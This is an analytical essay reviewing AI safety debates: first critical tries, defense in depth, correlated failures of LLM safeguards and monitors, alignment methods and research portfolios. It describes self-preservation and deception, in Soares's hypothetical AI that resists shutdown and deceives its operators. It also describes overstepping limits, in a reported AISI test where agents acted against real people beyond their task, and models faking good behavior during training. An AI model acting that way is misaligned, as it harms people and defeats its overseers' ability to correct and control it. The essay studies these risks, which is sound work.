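Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to build safety in early because late additions cost more and are sometimes impossible. They cited the 1984 aircraft report's figure that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early, and described it as drawn from several technologies. Hendrycks and Woodside instead applied the 75% to the *most* critical decisions. Neither version explains how anyone counted the decisions, and 75% of the decisions does not necessarily account for 75% of the risk. The advice may be good, but these gaps make the percentage weak evidence for it.

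Yudkowsky had also argued for starting safety work early, five years before Hendrycks's group did. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his first fictional dialogue, an investor asks a security expert to help a company that plans to build a working prototype of its trading drones before thinking about their security. The expert answers that nobody can add security afterwards. She guesses that a secure version would take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less.

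The investor objects that nobody can plan security for a product that does not exist yet. The expert tells her to write a plan anyway, since it will show her when one of her assumptions is wrong. This is sensible for a company with a product in mind, but a researcher working ten years ahead is more likely to solve the wrong problem. Transformer notes that in 2019, prominent researchers including Russell were still debating whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. The dominant approach at the time was trial and error in simulated environments. Language models then learned a good deal about human values from text. The computer scientist Stephen Casper also complained in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that past safety agendas bear little resemblance to today's main problems.

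Early work on general tools, such as detectors for unusual behavior, is less exposed to this problem than plans for one kind of AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wanted tested methods to be available in a crisis. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman, who thought people's actions in a crisis depend on "the ideas that are lying around". A government that suddenly decides to regulate AI will probably use whatever methods already exist.

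### The first critical try

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky's latest statement of the pessimists' case, opens with Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in 1976. No technician could reach it there, but its engineers had prepared for trouble by designing the lander to accept new software. After six years the battery was wearing out, and they sent an update to help it. The update accidentally overwrote the data that kept the antenna pointed at Earth. The lander stopped responding, and the engineers had no other way to correct it.

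Yudkowsky argued in June 2022 that developers can learn from their failures while AI systems are too weak to kill humanity, but that once a system is strong enough, a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He calls the first time people run such a system the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger from superintelligent AI comes from having to succeed on it.

Engineers usually deal with this problem by practicing on something similar. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued in 2022 that practice will not help enough, because AI systems will at some point take a "sharp left turn". He predicted that a system would become good at physics, engineering and psychology without much training in them, and that the training that had made it behave well would not carry over.

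His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored hunger and a sex drive in apes because these usually led them to leave more descendants. When those descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of pursuing reproduction for its own sake.

Soares thinks abilities carry over better because many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, while nothing similar pulls a system toward the particular goals its developers chose. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow instructions, answer moral questions correctly and let its operators shut it down, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. When the AI later becomes far more capable, it recognizes that it cannot achieve anything once it is switched off, so it resists shutdown and deceives its operators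 when that is useful.

If Soares is right, a long record of well-behaved models is weak evidence about the first dangerous one. In a follow-up, Soares complained that most alignment researchers were working on something else. He included a reply by his colleague Rob Bensinger to Stuart Armstrong, who planned to make image classifiers cautious in ambiguous situations, spread the method through industry, and gradually upgrade it for AGI. Bensinger thought that making classifiers cautious and making AGI safe were different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator, and that success with the first could create a false sense of progress on the second. Armstrong's collaborator Rebecca Gorman answered that researchers have to scale the problem down to something they can study now, and hoped that some of the methods would generalize.

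Soares and Bensinger were discussing plans other than Hendrycks's, and Yudkowsky's dialogues predate the 2022 argument. But the same objection applies to any program that starts with today's models and improves them gradually.

MIRI's dialogues also recommend the approach the pessimists would prefer, which is to have one simple and solid account of why a system is safe, with other defenses as backups. A nervous programmer hides the file that contains everyone's passwords, then encrypts it and hides the key. A better programmer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check but cannot turn back into the original. An attacker who reads that file still does not have the passwords, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody will ever read it. Similarly, an AI should pause by itself after a set amount of improvement, however fast the improvement comes,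 and wait for approval, so that its developer does not have to rely on someone pressing a stop button in time. This is close to Leveson's advice to remove a hazard instead of adding safeguards against it.

### Learning something or learning enough

Hendrycks and Woodside disputed the claim that people get only one chance. They argued that although humanity either goes extinct or does not, the probability of extinction can lie anywhere between zero and one, and people can lower it before they take the chance.

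The pessimists accept this. Soares calls it "silly" to look for provable safety guarantees, and would call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a far lower standard than Russell's. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that each side in a war also gets only one chance, and one of them often wins, so having one chance does not by itself make the odds bad.

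The disagreement is about where the odds start and how far practice can improve them. In the dialogue about the drones, the expert puts the odds against the company at a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which would still leave almost no chance of success. The same fivefold improvement is worth much more elsewhere on the curve:

| Chance of success before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds | Nines gained |
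|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Five in a million | Almost none |
| 15% | 47% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 83% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.7 |

Hendrycks and Woodside's example of an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% belongs near the bottom of this table. Yudkowsky thinks AI belongs near the top, where a modest improvement hardly helps and the expert advises people to give up on the project.

But many modest improvements can add up even there. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first dangerous AI would have 20 separate flaws, and that each one has a 50% chance of killing everyone unless someone repairs it. The chance of survival starts at about one in a million, and every repair doubles it. After ten repairs it is about one in a thousand, after 18 it is one in four, and after 20 everyone survives. The first ten repairs barely raise the chance of survival, but without them the last ten would only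 bring it to about one in a thousand.

A sharp left turn would mean that some of the flaws do not exist in weaker systems, so nobody can find them by testing those systems. If ten of the 20 appear only in the dangerous system, testing weaker ones can never raise the chance of survival above one in a thousand. If only one does, testing can raise it to 50%. People in this debate could all agree that testing helps and still disagree about how many flaws appear only in the dangerous system, and therefore about the chance of survival.

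The participants took a long time to separate the two questions. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the researcher Paul Christiano agreed that there will be a first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of often confusing this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026, readers argued about whether he had ever made the stronger claim. Several concluded that the real question was whether people would learn enough.

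In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complicated task that people got right the first time. They first practiced in safer settings similar enough to teach them what they needed. Two months before the landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometers of the surface and came back. Carlsmith recognizes that the pessimists' main worry is that AI allows no such rehearsal. He also suggests trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever in a position to kill everyone, which would avoid one kind of critical try.

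Some evidence since 2022 favors reducing risk in steps. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought existing methods would be enough. He argued that progress had been extremely smooth, so developers could fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also said the company can develop its safeguards gradually along with its models. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes noticing when a model is misaligned and correcting it, even if nobody has solved alignment. It compares this to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

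But Leike also said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Models have advanced a good deal since then. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organization, found that methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break once models are far beyond human ability.

Soares had said beforehand that good behavior from weaker models would not reassure him. He admitted this was inconvenient, because people who doubt him now may go on doubting him until it is too late. He said two things could change his mind, either a technical understanding of intelligence that contradicted his theory or models that passed important thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he did not specify the thresholds, and said he hoped to recognize them when he saw them. Smooth progress should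 make a sudden turn seem somewhat less likely, but no one can say by how much without knowing where he expected it.

According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls for suspending all efforts to make machines think, so the pessimists would not let companies continue while waiting for a perfect solution. They differ more sharply here from the 2022 argument, which gives no rule for when to stop. Lowering the chance of extinction from 50% to 40% is an improvement but not a good reason to go ahead.

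### Measuring nines

Leveson objects to counting nines because reliability is not the same as safety, an objection that doesn't depend on superintelligence. High reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. For example, an elevator that constantly stops between floors because two sensors disagree is unreliable, but it protects its passengers from falling.

Counting catastrophes instead of component failures would avoid this confusion but would make the nines almost impossible to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 uses without a failure. A company can run that test on a filter for dangerous requests. The same method would require about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk of one is below 0.01%.

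A company could try to calculate the larger risk from the failure rates of the parts. Dobbe explains that system theorists distrust such calculations because the systems are too complex to study part by part, but not random enough for statistics alone to describe them. For example, employees who learn that a filter is 99.99% reliable may stop checking what gets through.

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reached a similar conclusion after an MIT workshop on STAMP, Leveson's accident model. He complains in *AI Safety Category Error* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) that people who talk about AI safety treat AI as a whole system when it is only a component. "Stop waiting for AI to be safe," he writes. "Start building systems that are." This is good advice for an agent that pays bills, because the company can limit how much money the agent can send. It is harder to follow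 for an AI that can circumvent the other components.

### The 2025 argument about technical solutions

Hendrycks and Woodside warned against expecting a single solution, but it is unclear how many people expected one. In March 2025, Casper argued that the safety community acted as if there would be one. He thought its members expected one decisive moment and put too much of their effort into technical alignment. In his view, even perfect alignment would make AI safe only if the people in control were responsible and the wider system caused no disaster. He compared this to nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, whether producing energy or destroying cities, but still leaves everyone at risk of nuclear war. He wanted the community to focus on government capacity, accountability and disaster preparedness, and expected the work never to end.

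A reader replied that practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about regulation and competition, and asked whom Casper was arguing against. He mentioned that MIRI had moved from technical research to governance. Soares is another counterexample, since he wrote in 2022 that success will require overcoming political and moral obstacles as well as technical ones. Casper told the reader that he was describing how people acted, not what they said. The reader admitted that he did not know how funders split their money between technical work and governance, and Casper gave no figures either, so neither could show whether the balance was wrong.

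They also disagreed about whether better alignment methods are necessary. Casper thought it more likely than not that existing methods were good enough. The reader expected future AI to make alignment much harder. He compared alignment methods to the strictest biological laboratories, which are worth inventing even though some researchers will work on dangerous viruses without them. Meanwhile, other people can persuade or force those researchers to use the safer laboratories.

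An account of Chernobyl in the comments on *Irretrievability* supports both men. According to the commenter, at least two people had calculated how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did, and described this in classified reports. The authorities considered the repair too expensive and told operators to avoid those conditions. But the control room did not display the value operators needed to do so, which had to be calculated by a computer in another building. If this is accurate, somebody had solved the technical problem before the critical moment, and the institution failed to use the solution.

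Another reader doubted that the struggle would be endless. He expected people to hand control to much more intelligent successors within a few decades, and thought most of today's coordination problems would then be easy to solve. Casper thought human institutions were unlikely to lose control like this, and worried that people could use the prediction to justify harmful actions. The dispute also matters for the 2022 argument, because extra nines have steeply diminishing returns if the danger lasts only a few decades.

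### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still hope for something stronger than a good record in tests. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and others described an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will avoid them. The proof may show only that the probability of harm is below some limit, so the guarantee would still be a number of nines, supported by a proof instead of 30,000 years of testing.

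Engineers can write all three parts for an elevator: a model of the motor and doors, a rule that the doors must not open between floors, and a proof that the controller follows the rule. The proof would not cover a corroded cable if the engineers left it out of the model. A proof about an AI that talks to millions of people would need a model of how those people might respond, and nobody has one. The specification can also be wrong, as it was for the Mars lander, and a verifier would still have approved the lander's software.

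In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky goes further and writes that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, although one commenter thought this was too strong. Dobbe is more hopeful about limited uses and recommends combining machine learning with guarantees from control theory. This seems reasonable for machines in settings that engineers can describe well.

Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has become more optimistic for other reasons. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer reports that current models were more aligned than he had expected, and that he hoped AI could be used to oversee stronger AI. His new estimate is equivalent to a little over one nine of safety.

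## Several layers of defense and several research bets

A safeguard that stops nine out of ten dangerous actions has one nine of reliability. Adding a second safeguard that catches different mistakes is often an easier way to gain more nines than perfecting the first. Hendrycks and his coauthors therefore recommended several safeguards on each AI system. They applied the same idea to research, and wanted safety researchers as a group to pursue several approaches because nobody knew which ones would work.

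### Principles of safe design

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed design principles that dangerous industries share. The examples below again use the AI agent that pays a company's bills.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Similar components back each other up, so no single one is critical | A second copy of the payment checker runs on another server |
| Defense in depth | Several layers of defense, so that one can stop what another misses | A program checks each payment, a clerk reviews large ones, and the bank looks for fraud |
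| Loose coupling | A failure in one part does not quickly spread to others | Payments wait a day before the money leaves |
| Separation of duties | No one agent can control or misuse the system alone | The agent that adds new suppliers cannot pay them |
| Least privilege | Each agent has only the permissions its task requires | The agent can use one account, up to a monthly limit |
| Fail-safes | The system fails gracefully | If the checker crashes, payments stop |

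They also listed transparency, which helps people understand what a system is doing. Hendrycks covered principles of safe design again in his 2024 textbook.

Redundancy mainly protects against breakdowns. A second copy of a payment checker keeps working if the first one's server fails, but it has the same bugs, so a forged bill that gets past one copy gets past both. A clerk who phones the supplier will probably make different mistakes.

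Separation of duties has a similar weakness if the two agents run on the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses this problem in software development, where one model may write a program, defend it and test it. The paper calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends", and a company that uses one model for every job has very little of it.

### The cost of a shared flaw

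Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 10. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from a flaw that all three share. Perhaps none of them can recognize a forged bill from a real supplier. The shared flaw lets 5% of dangerous actions past all three. Each safeguard also misses another 5% for reasons of its own, which is 5 out of the remaining 95. The total is

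0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 1 in 20. The shared flaw makes the combination fifty times worse, although each safeguard is exactly as good as before.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, it corresponds to a hole in the same place in every slice. More slices with that hole would not help, and the choice of a fourth safeguard therefore depends on more than its own miss rate:

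| Fourth safeguard | Dangerous actions that get past all four |
|---|---|
| Misses 1 in 10, half of them because of the shared flaw | Still about 1 in 20 |
| Misses half, but independently of the others | About 1 in 40 |
| Misses 1 in 10, independently of the others | About 1 in 200 |

A mediocre safeguard can add more protection than a good one, and a company that tests its safeguards one at a time would not discover this.

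### Do AI safeguards fail together?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that each looked for a pattern in the action's text. The others were language models that read and judged the action. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

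Two of the language models each missed 10.5%. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses had been independent. That is almost exactly what two safeguards would miss if they shared half their flaws, as in the example above. The rules alone missed slightly more, 13.4%, but the rules and one of these models together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses had been independent.

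Yang also found that a safeguard's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules about cloud services cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but panels of three language models had already caught all the additional actions these rules flagged. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but still stopped a few that such panels had let through.

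The result for rules combined with a model is encouraging but may be too favorable, because developers had tuned the rules on some of the test actions and patched them after seeing others. On a separate set that covered unfamiliar subjects, the rules missed 53%. No one in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards, so the numbers apply only to ordinary mistakes.

It is unclear why the language models missed the same actions. Some actions are hard for anyone to judge, and Yang estimated that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The cause matters because a different model might correct a mistake that comes from similar training, but it would probably not help with an action whose description leaves out the important facts.

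Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among the programs decides the output. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked without communicating, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

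Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs each. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

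Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times each on average, which is worse than the average single program. The simplest explanation is that in the groups that failed, two programs had the same bug and outvoted the third. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed less than once on average.

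*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without an error from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and that share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

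The models' wrong answers to ordinary questions overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

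The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. A good exam question has one especially tempting wrong answer, and people who studied separately would often choose it too. The trend toward more shared errors among accurate models is more worrying, because companies will presumably want to use their best models as safeguards. Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer key rather than in the models, since such mistakes probably affect some of the questions that good models still get wrong.

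Overlap also affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that monitors its agents with its own model should expect a similar bias.

A vote among many models can even do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best model. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong on a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of the gap between 84% and 91% probably comes from giving weak models an equal vote.

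Extra safeguards still help. Even the two language models in Yang's test together had half as many misses as either had alone. But anyone who multiplies the miss rates of similar models will badly underestimate the danger.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment methods

A common flaw can also enter during training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods by asking which of seven conditions might make each one fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train their models:

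- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they prefer;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

Dung and Mai conclude that five of the seven conditions threaten all three methods. The model's abilities might jump too far ahead of its supervisor's. It might learn early in training to fake good behavior. It might become broadly misaligned after narrow training, as happened with the models trained on insecure code. Checking its work might be about as hard as doing it. The model might also behave well on the training examples but generalize dangerously from them.

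Dung and Mai found that only one condition, dangerous generalization from training, threatened both debate and representation engineering, so they recommended research on combining the two. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This might expose a model that is faking, although nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it does not depend on anyone judging the model's answers.

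This analysis is useful for choosing research topics, but it cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. Dung and Mai reasoned from the design of the methods and ran no experiments. They count a condition against a method if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two methods can share a condition and still usually fail at different times. If each independently failed half the time under that condition, both would fail together only a quarter of the time. Some of the ratings are also uncertain. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. Their table lists this method as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

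Their advice to researchers follows from the arithmetic of the fourth safeguard. They argue that an approach whose weaknesses differ from those of the others often deserves priority over a more reliable one that would fail when the others do. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, developers might switch to another training method if models trained in the current way began to resist shutdown. Such a reserve could be valuable, but someone would have to fund the development of a method that no product uses.

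### Layered defenses in 2026

By 2026 defense in depth had become a common strategy at AI companies. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at release and in monitoring afterward. The 2026 edition recommends layering several approaches, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives an example based on the report, in which a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and marks the outputs so that investigators can trace them later.

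Companies have also adopted the term "defense in depth." Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and added several layers of defense. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a reassessment of how staff design the tests. These are different kinds of protection, so they are less likely to share a flaw than three monitors would be. For instance, a block on internet access can work even if a monitor misses what the agent is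 doing.

Monitoring may be getting less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A company does not show that its layers are independent by describing them. It could test this as Yang did, by sending the same dangerous actions through every layer and counting how many get past all of them. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions get through, the layers would have to stop every one of about 3,000 varied examples. Testers would also need examples unlike the ones the developers used to build the safeguards, and these may be harder to find.

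### A portfolio of research

Hendrycks and Woodside compared a research field to an investor, who should not put all their money into one stock, however promising. If a field works only on the best approach and that approach fails, the field has no alternatives.

The main example was reinforcement learning. Safety researchers had worked on it heavily because it seemed the most likely route to AGI and, in principle, covered a wider range of problems. Much of the progress then came from other kinds of deep learning, which few safety researchers were studying. The criticism is fair, but easier to make in hindsight. RLHF has since become a standard part of training language models, so dropping reinforcement learning altogether would have been the opposite mistake.

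Hendrycks and Woodside gave further reasons to diversify. It would let researchers proceed without first settling whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. Neglected problems may also become disproportionately hard to fix. If the effort needed to fix a problem grows with the square of the number of years people ignore it, fixing it every year for ten years takes 10 units of effort, and fixing it once at the end takes 100. They had no measurements showing that safety problems behave like this, although the history of internet security suggests that some do.

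They did not want each researcher to work on many topics, since a person usually does better by specializing. The danger is that everyone chooses the same specialty because they all judge it the most important.

### Factors that multiply

Another argument for spreading effort is that a technical solution depends on other factors to succeed. Hendrycks and Woodside thought these factors multiply. For example, a brilliant researcher with no time for research will produce nothing, and becoming more brilliant will not help. Similarly, a safe design prevents little harm if it costs too much to use, or if a company that ignores it builds the most powerful system.

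Suppose, as a made-up example, that a good outcome needs a method that works, a price that companies can afford and a company willing to use it. The chances are 90%, 90% and 10%, and they are independent. The chance of all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%.

Perfecting the method raises this only to 9%. Increasing companies' willingness from 10% to 20% raises it to 16.2%.

Three safeguards stop a dangerous action if any one of them works, but in this calculation a single failure is enough to spoil the outcome. The calculation is therefore a good argument for working on safety culture, costs and regulation as well as technical methods. It does not support funding several technical methods that would do the same job, because only one of them has to work.

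Hendrycks and Woodside overstated the point when they wrote that focusing on the most important factor means "essentially setting everything else to zero". A factor that safety researchers neglect stays roughly where it is, and other people may improve it. For example, companies reduce the cost of running their models without encouragement from safety researchers. The model also fits poorly with Hendrycks and Mazeika's risk equation, in which hazard, exposure and vulnerability multiply. If any one of those became zero, there would be no risk and no need to work on the other two.

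### An objection to the comparison with investing

A reader who did interpretability research objected to the comparison with investing. Investors diversify to make their returns less variable, and they accept a somewhat lower average return in exchange. The reader argued that people in AI safety should care only about lowering the chance of catastrophe, so they have no reason to accept a higher chance of it in order to diversify.

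Two independent approaches show when the reader is right. Suppose the stronger one would succeed with 40% probability if it got all the money, the weaker one would succeed with 20%, and one success is enough. If each approach's chance is proportional to its funding, an even split leaves them with 20% and 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%,

which is much worse than putting everything into the stronger approach.

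Now suppose returns diminish, so that each approach's chance grows with the square root of its share of the money. A quarter of the money then buys half of the full chance. If the stronger approach gets 80% of the money and the weaker one gets 20%, their chances are about 35.8% and 8.9%, and the combined chance is about 42%.

| How the chance of success grows with money | Even split | 80/20 split | Everything on the stronger approach |
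|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root (diminishing returns) | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| In proportion | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| With the square (increasing returns) | 14.5% | 26% | 40% |

Even with diminishing returns, the even split does worse than funding only the stronger approach, and the best possible split does better by less than two percentage points. That small gain also depends on the two approaches succeeding or failing independently. If the weaker approach could succeed only when the stronger one did, the 80/20 split would give a 36% chance of success, and the money spent on the weaker one would be wasted.

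The reader thought returns probably increase at first, because research is hard to do alone, and diminish once a topic has enough people. To the reader, it was not obvious that AI safety, a small field, had reached that point. If alignment work is useful only once it is fully mature, it might be best to concentrate on the approach most likely to fit AGI. The reader also said that people have different talents, and that they themselves had been much more productive at interpretability than at anything else. Such differences can spread people across topics even if no one considers variance.

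The reader still favored a diverse portfolio on balance, because trying an approach shows how good it is. In the example, if nobody knows which approach has the 40% chance, a random choice succeeds 30% of the time. If a trial that costs a tenth of the budget can identify the better approach, spending the rest on that approach gives a 36% chance, even if the chance of success is proportional to spending. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly wrote that research can help decide what to fund next. This is a better reason to diversify than the comparison with stocks, but it supports running small trials and then concentrating funding on the best approach, rather than funding every approach equally forever.

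How many topics researchers should pursue also depends on the size of the field. The thousandth person to join one topic will probably add much less than the tenth, so researchers in a field as large as Hendrycks hoped for would have good reason to spread out across many topics. A few dozen people might do better to work together on two or three problems.

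## Safety research that also advances capabilities

Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to recruit much of the machine-learning field. One pillar of their program, minimal capabilities externalities, was meant to make this safe. In economics, an externality is a side effect that falls on other people, such as smoke from a factory. Here it is an increase in general capabilities, which could bring dangerous systems closer.

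Hendrycks and Mazeika used "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions, but not skills for a single field, such as modeling the climate. A more capable model can be safer because it can better anticipate the consequences of its actions and recognize what people consider harmful. It can also do more damage if it has bad goals or a malicious user. They compared this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable and quick-witted person is not necessarily honest or kind.

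The safety–capabilities balance is how safe a system is relative to how capable it is. To show that a method improves this balance, a researcher measures its effect on both a safety metric and a measure of general capabilities, such as the score in Atari video games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

### Anomaly detection and ImageNet

A classifier trained on ImageNet names the object in a photograph. An anomaly detector built on that classifier should flag photographs of anything outside the categories the classifier learned. The detector scores each image by how unusual it seems. Researchers grade the detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC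 of 100%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika found that, across a range of models, more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by training a better classifier. But when Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend to 100% accuracy, it reached an anomaly-detection AUROC of only about 88%. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level that catches 90% of anomalies also flags about 35% of ordinary images, which is so many false alarms that its operators would soon stop reading them.

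The 88% figure depends on the trend staying linear beyond the models on the plot, and a different set of anomalies would give a different number. Researchers often improve anomaly detection without changing the classifier, which is better evidence that detection can improve without a gain in accuracy. They find a better way to use a finished model to recognize anomalies, so its accuracy stays the same.

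Suppose AUROC normally rises by half a point for each extra point of accuracy. Three hypothetical methods might then compare as follows.

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in AUROC | Gain expected from the trend | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger classifier | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Read the same classifier better | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do both in a new way | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

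The last method improves the balance most, but it has the side effect that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to at least improve the balance, and suggested that more cautious ones leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. They also spoke loosely of a safety–capabilities ratio, which should not be taken literally because nobody has a common unit for the two, and a method that added no capability would have an infinite ratio however little safety it added.

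### Truthfulness and user preferences

Some safety goals include a capability goal. Hendrycks and Woodside divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A weather forecaster, for example, is accurate if she usually gets the weather right, calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and honest if she reports what she believes. An inaccurate forecaster can still be honest, and calibrated too if she admits how little she knows. Hendrycks and Woodside counted calibration and honesty as safety goals but accuracy as a capability. They thought a model that sought truth above all would be a general research machine, which companies would probably use to build better AI.

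Hendrycks and Woodside chose honesty as a research area for this reason, but they noted that a lie detector might uncover knowledge missing from a model's answers and so help developers get better performance from it.

Hendrycks and Woodside objected more strongly to training on user preferences, the basis of RLHF, because users prefer clever models. Companies had long collected similar ratings to improve translation, advertising and search. They wanted researchers to model lasting human values instead, such as wellbeing, friendship, impartiality and keeping promises. For ethical theories that judge an act by its consequences, which a model has to predict, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended using whatever predictive ability the model already had.

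One criticism they listed was that ethics is too unsettled to leave to a machine. Preferences are at least easy to collect, which is probably part of why companies kept using them.

The rule also raises a practical problem for safety methods that reduce capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside expected that making models averse to gaining power would reduce their general capabilities, so this research easily passes the test. But they asked what military would want such a model, and acknowledged that developers are less likely to adopt a method that makes a model worse. Researchers who follow the strict rule and want their methods used therefore have to find safety improvements that barely change capabilities.

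Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that some safety problems appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers must help build them. They replied that many neglected problems did not require this, and that safety researchers could wait for others to advance capabilities and then study the results. They were also not persuaded by companies that wanted to race ahead because they believed their motives were the purest, and doubted that anyone could reliably keep a large lead. However, Hendrycks and Woodside allowed that advancing capabilities as a side effect might become more acceptable if safety research could no longer progress without it.

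### Christiano and Hendrycks

In a January 2023 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people describe capabilities and alignment as separate directions but "they're almost the same thing". A reader posted the remarks online as *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, and Paul Christiano and Hendrycks argued about them in the comments.

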